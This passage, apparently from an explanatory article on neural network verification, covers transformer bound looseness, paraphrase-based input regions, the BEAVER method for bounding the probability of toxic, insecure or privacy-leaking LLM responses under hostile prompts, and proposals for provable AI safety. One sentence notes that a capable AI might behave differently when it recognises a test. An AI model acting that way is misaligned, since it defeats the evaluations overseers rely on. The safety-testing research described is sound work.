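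*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways of splitting the work between two processors. The first divides both the weights and the coefficients. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But computing tight bounds inside a divided section would require constant communication between the processors, so the method uses interval bounds there. This did not change the bounds on a two-layer digit classifier, but it changed them by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The bounds were still valid, but far too loose to prove much.

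The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer while the verifier is using it. It produces the same bounds as a single processor and reduces peak memory on wide networks by 34% to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 networks. They also found that once branch and bound starts, the slopes that alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts for each unit take up more memory than the weights, and dividing the weights does not reduce that memory.

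### Attention and long inputs

Even with unlimited memory, the bounds for a language model would probably be too loose. Language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). In an attention layer, the network scores each token's relation to every other token by multiplying numbers derived from the two. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output for each token is a weighted average of values from all the tokens. The verifier must therefore bound products of two varying quantities, which also caused trouble with the pendulum's energy property.

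Suppose two tokens have values between 0.9 and 1.1 and attention weights between 0.25 and 0.75. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of the values must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If the verifier bounds each product separately, it ignores that constraint and gets 0.225 to 0.825 for each product and 0.45 to 1.65 for their sum. That range is six times as wide as the true one, and it becomes the input to the next layer.

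Longer inputs make this worse. Eight tokens have 64 scores between them, and a thousand tokens have a million. If every token can change a little, the possible effects also add up. Troxell and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees robustness for a classifier with one attention layer. The correct class must lead by more than

2 · L_head · L_attn · √n · ε,

where n is the number of tokens, ε is the largest change to any input number, and the two L's limit how strongly the final part of the network and the attention layer can react. An input with a hundred times as many tokens needs ten times the lead. A network can be robust without meeting this condition, but then the proof has to come from a more expensive method.

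In their competition report, Kaulen and colleagues explain that the proposers of the vision transformers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The networks have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The proposers also replaced the usual normalisation step, which divides by the spread of the current values, with one that uses fixed numbers after training.

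Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems in 2026, compared with 123 for alpha-beta-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would be hard to notice, as with Marabou's in 2023, because the proposers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT also received ten penalties that year for incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems.

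*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether its most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 cases. The method multiplies its estimate of the possible change by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases, but a factor of 2 was needed to remove the unsound results. Random sampling and attacks then found no errors in 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that the certificates are correct, but not a proof, because the safety factor was chosen to remove the unsound results.

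### Regions of paraphrases

The radius of 0.002 in such a result is also hard to interpret for text. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "increase" and "decrease", tend to have similar embeddings. A small change to an embedding can therefore reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase that shares no words with the original may be far away. Most points close to a word's embedding also don't correspond to any word, whereas every point in the region around an image is a picture that somebody could show to the network.

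Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, whose sentence classifiers appear in the competition table, build regions from paraphrases instead. Ladner and colleagues describe the procedure, which starts with a sentence such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. The classifier should recognise this question so that the chatbot can answer honestly. Programs alter the sentence's characters and words, and a language model rewrites the whole sentence. An existing network, Sentence-BERT, turns each version into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains all the embeddings, and the verifier must prove that the classifier labels every point in it correctly. A second set of sentences consists of medical questions.

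The box follows the meaning better than a fixed distance does, because it is wide in directions where paraphrases differ and narrow in the others. But it contains much more than the paraphrases. If two versions of a sentence had the two-number embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also include (0, 1), which might belong to a sentence with a different meaning or to no sentence at all. That box has only four corners, while a 30-dimensional box has about a billion. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box.

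In 2026, the winner proved the property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. The benchmark does not require a counterexample to match any real sentence, so these violations do not show that users could fool the classifier in 662 ways. Testing that would require a search for sentences whose embeddings lie near the counterexamples. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the much larger model that produces the embeddings. If Sentence-BERT gives a new paraphrase an embedding outside the verified boxes, the proofs do not apply to it.

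### Bounding what a language model writes

Another approach is to fix the prompt and examine the range of possible responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce both harmless and harmful responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a response obeys a rule. The method only has to run the network, so loose bounds on attention layers do not affect it.

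The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER keeps a list of partial responses and always extends the most probable one. When a response is complete, BEAVER checks whether it obeys the rule. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses found to obey the rule, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those found to break it.

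Suppose the rule forbids insults and the model starts its response with "Thanks" (probability 0.7), "You" (0.2) or "Go" (0.1).

1. BEAVER continues "Thanks" first. The response ends there with probability 0.9, so the complete response "Thanks" has a probability of 0.63. It obeys the rule, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.63.
2. The most probable partial response is now "You". The next token is "idiot" with probability 0.6, which gives "You idiot" a probability of 0.12.
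3. That response always ends there, and it breaks the rule. The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.88.

The model has run four times, once to get the first tokens and once for each continuation. The probability of an acceptable response is now certain to be between 0.63 and 0.88. The 0.25 gap is the total probability of the responses BEAVER has not finished. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one partial response at a time can settle everything above a given probability with fewer model runs.

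They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, each with 300 prompts that included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. In the first task, a response broke the rule if it contained an email address from a leaked collection of messages from the company Enron. In the second, it broke the rule if it contained insecure lines of C or C++ code, and in the third, if it contained text that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of breaking the rule was certain to be above 10%. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes.

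The baseline for BEAVER was a verifier that draws random responses and counts the probability of each distinct one. BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts and 1.2 times as many code prompts as the baseline did, with fewer runs of the model. For Gemma-3-12B, it certified 281 toxicity prompts as risky, while the baseline certified 52.

A tester who simply sampled responses and counted the toxic ones would have exposed nearly all of the other 229 prompts, although the estimate would have come with a confidence level instead of a guarantee. The sampling verifier had a harder task because it had to reach certainty, and toxic text can take thousands of forms that are each improbable. The budget allowed about 78 full-length responses per prompt. If a model breaks the rule 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no violation in 78 draws is about 1 in 3,700. For Gemma, toxic responses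 had at least 68% of the probability on average.

BEAVER should have a larger advantage with rare responses. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.002, 78 draws would miss it about 86% of the time. BEAVER is designed to find every response whose probability is above a chosen tolerance, which was 0.001 for code and toxicity. To save memory, though, the tested version sets aside the least likely next tokens, up to 1% of the probability at each step. It counts these tokens as unresolved, so its bounds remain valid, but it could miss a rare harmful response. A test with planted rare violations would show how often this happens.

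The method also works only for short responses. The group limited them to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for code and toxicity, while assistants routinely write hundreds or thousands. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the probability of the most likely response would fall below 0.001 by the 66th token. Any complete response at least that long would be below the tolerance, so BEAVER could settle only violations that appear early in the text.

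Wadhwa and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each of ten coding prompts, they sampled 50 chains of reasoning and applied BEAVER to the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed these cases, though ten prompts are too few to show how common they are.

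### Certificates for many prompts

BEAVER's bounds cover one prompt at a time, while a statistical certificate covers a whole distribution of prompts. To produce a certificate, a tester specifies the distribution, draws prompts from it at random, checks each one and calculates a confidence interval for the share that fails. Many such certificates also sample the responses, so the check on each prompt is statistical too. Wadhwa and colleagues sample only the prompts and use BEAVER to check each one.

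The table gives their results for 300 prompts per task. "Open" means that the bounds were too far apart to decide.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
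| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B have similar results on code but very different results on toxicity. With 95% confidence, at least 14% of the toxicity prompts in the distribution are risky for Qwen3-4B and at least 90% are risky for Gemma. The open prompts cannot explain this difference, because even if all 104 were risky for Qwen3-4B, it would have 158 risky prompts in total, far fewer than Gemma's 281.

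On code, the models can't be ranked because some prompts remain unresolved. Llama has the most prompts certified as risky, but its true number could be from 155 to 275, and Qwen3-30B's from 97 to 243. On the email task, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts are risky, and the confidence intervals overlap.

This is close to the comparison Qin and colleagues wanted, in which a property distinguishes models that an ordinary score cannot tell apart. But the five models differ in size and age and come from three developers, and the study did not match them on an ordinary benchmark. A developer could test the idea directly by calculating such a certificate for several fine-tuned versions of one model with the same benchmark score.

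The confidence interval also applies only to the stated distribution. Here that combines 32 or 50 basic requests with a collection of hostile instructions, so the interval doesn't measure how the models respond to ordinary users. The rules can also count a guess as a leak. In the email task, each prompt shows five names with addresses from the same organisation, so a model that had never seen the Enron messages could work out the pattern and guess a sixth address.

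### Could proofs cover frontier systems?

Some researchers think that proofs should eventually cover even the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

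An AI system could propose a plan or program with a proof that it is safe, and a small, trusted checker could reject anything without a valid proof. This would not need to involve verifying the system's billions of weights, so the system could be arbitrarily large and opaque. Supporters also argue that testing is especially unreliable for a very capable system, which might behave differently when it recognises a test.

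Critics reply that the proof is easier than modeling the physical world accurately. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. To prove that a molecule is harmless, for example, one would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed data about its state, and nobody has either. Specifying the property to be proved is just as difficult. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they used an automatic classifier to define toxicity.

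The competition has small working examples of all three parts. In one group of problems, the network to be verified combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety condition. These systems have only two to six state variables. Another group concerns the drone controller. The winner proved the property in 68 of its 80 problems and found counterexamples in the other 12. But the model of the drone's motion is itself a small neural network, trained to approximate the real equations. The proofs therefore apply to this approximate model, and someone would have to bound its error before relying on them for a real drone.

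The approach looks promising for systems like these, where engineers already have good equations and can define what counts as a failure. For an assistant that talks to the public, the critics seem right for now, because nobody has a model of how a conversation affects a person that is accurate enough to support a proof, and more computing power would not produce one.

AI may reduce the work needed to produce proofs. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on years of research, and it received no penalties. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be especially valuable for AI-written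 verifiers, since perhaps no person has read all of their code.
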